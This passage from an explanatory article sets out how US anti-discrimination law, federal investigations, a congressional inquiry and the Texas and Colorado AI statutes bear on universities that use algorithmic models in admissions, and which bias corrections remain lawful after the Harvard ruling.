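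A university that never checks its model for unequal effects has no notes on them, and applicants would find it hard to sue over those effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act on unequal effects under their own regulations, but the Justice Department removed that part of its rules in December 2025. A tool that selects one group at half the rate of another (an impact ratio of 0.5) but does not use race as an input is hard to challenge unless someone can show that its developers wanted that result or deliberately used a proxy for race. EU law bans indirect discrimination in education, which occurs when a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, and claimants do not have to prove intent.

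American universities can reduce the risk by separating the people who measure bias from those who select applicants. An analyst could hold the racial data, run the comparison after the admissions round has closed and report only which features show unusual patterns. In a paired audit, an auditor can change the names on copied files without knowing any real applicant's race, though the audit can still miss bias that works through proxies.

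### Which corrections remain lawful

Of the corrections researchers have tried, selecting the top applicants from each racial group separately most clearly violates the law. Adding points based on race would also be illegal. Even in 2003, when universities could still consider race in admissions, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan formula that gave minority applicants 20 points out of 150.

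Reweighing past cases by race before training is much more contestable. The finished model need not take an applicant's race as an input, in which case applicants with otherwise identical files get identical scores. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St Louis, argued in 2022 that removing an unfair disadvantage from an algorithm need not count as a racial preference, since nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model. The opposing argument is that the developer assigned the weights by race to change who gets in, and that Roberts warned in his opinion against doing indirectly what a university may not do directly.

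Timing may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that New Haven acted illegally when it threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Court added that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. By analogy, a university is probably safer correcting a model before the admissions round than re-ranking applicants after seeing the results. But *Ricci* was decided before the Harvard ruling and under a different statute, so it is only a guide.

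Changes that ignore race are legally safest, especially if the university has a reason to make them regardless of their effect on racial diversity. It could drop the preference for the children of alumni, replace a label that reflects old prejudices, or delete a college's past record because it rests on only six applicants. It can also favour low-income and first-generation applicants, the groups the Irvine researchers corrected for, though this would recover only part of the lost racial diversity.

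The law is unsettled on whether a university may choose a race-neutral rule partly for its effect on racial diversity. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for pupils from each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, noting that Asian American applicants still did well under it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Justice Department took a stricter view in July 2025 guidance, warning institutions against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria chosen to favour a race. On that view, a university's motive could make an otherwise legal correction for bias illegal.

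The Harvard ruling left one narrow exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A university might qualify if an audit proved that its own selectors had penalised minority applicants, but the same audit could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the university.

### Federal investigations

Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division until shortly after the November 2026 midterm elections, said that month that she had opened more than 100 investigations into American universities. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026), dozens of universities now send the division data every quarter. Dhillon did not say how many of the investigations concern admissions, and the department has also pursued universities over antisemitism. The department's suit for Harvard's admissions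 records failed on 2 November, when a judge ruled that the government had not met procedural requirements.

Dhillon also said that the division, which has traditionally used statisticians to analyse admissions data, is exploring the use of AI. She did not name any tools or say how staff would use them. AI could read the essays and letters that a regression leaves out, and this might settle some disputes about missing variables. It could also learn from those files to treat ordinary signs of holistic review as signs of racial preference. The dispute over Harvard's personal rating would come up again, because someone must decide whether a rating is evidence of merit or a product of bias before any program can adjust for it.

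Congress has taken less direct action. In a September 2026 letter, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office how colleges check that the AI they use in admissions and scholarship decisions is accurate and impartial. It also asked how colleges detect applicants' own use of AI, and how well this works. The letter names no college under investigation. *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Walberg, hoped the answers would help to determine "whether Congress should act". A year earlier, the heads of the House and Senate Judiciary committees had asked the College Board about enrolment software, mainly out of concern that colleges might use it to maximise profits or coordinate prices and admissions (*US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management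 software*, MLex, 2025).

### State laws

A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 bans the development or use of AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Unequal results alone do not prove intent, so the law adds little to Title VI for a model that picks up bias from old files by accident.

Colorado went further in 2024 by passing the first broad state law on AI, but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, which include those on education enrolment and opportunity, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Organisations must notify people before such a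 decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, or face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The new law drops the old one's impact assessments and its duties on algorithmic discrimination, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

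Much will depend on what "materially influence" means. A college could argue that its own ranking has no material influence by citing the 2021–22 experiment in which showing officers the higher of two scores made little difference to admissions. But every file in that experiment had a score, so it did not test what officers would have decided without one.
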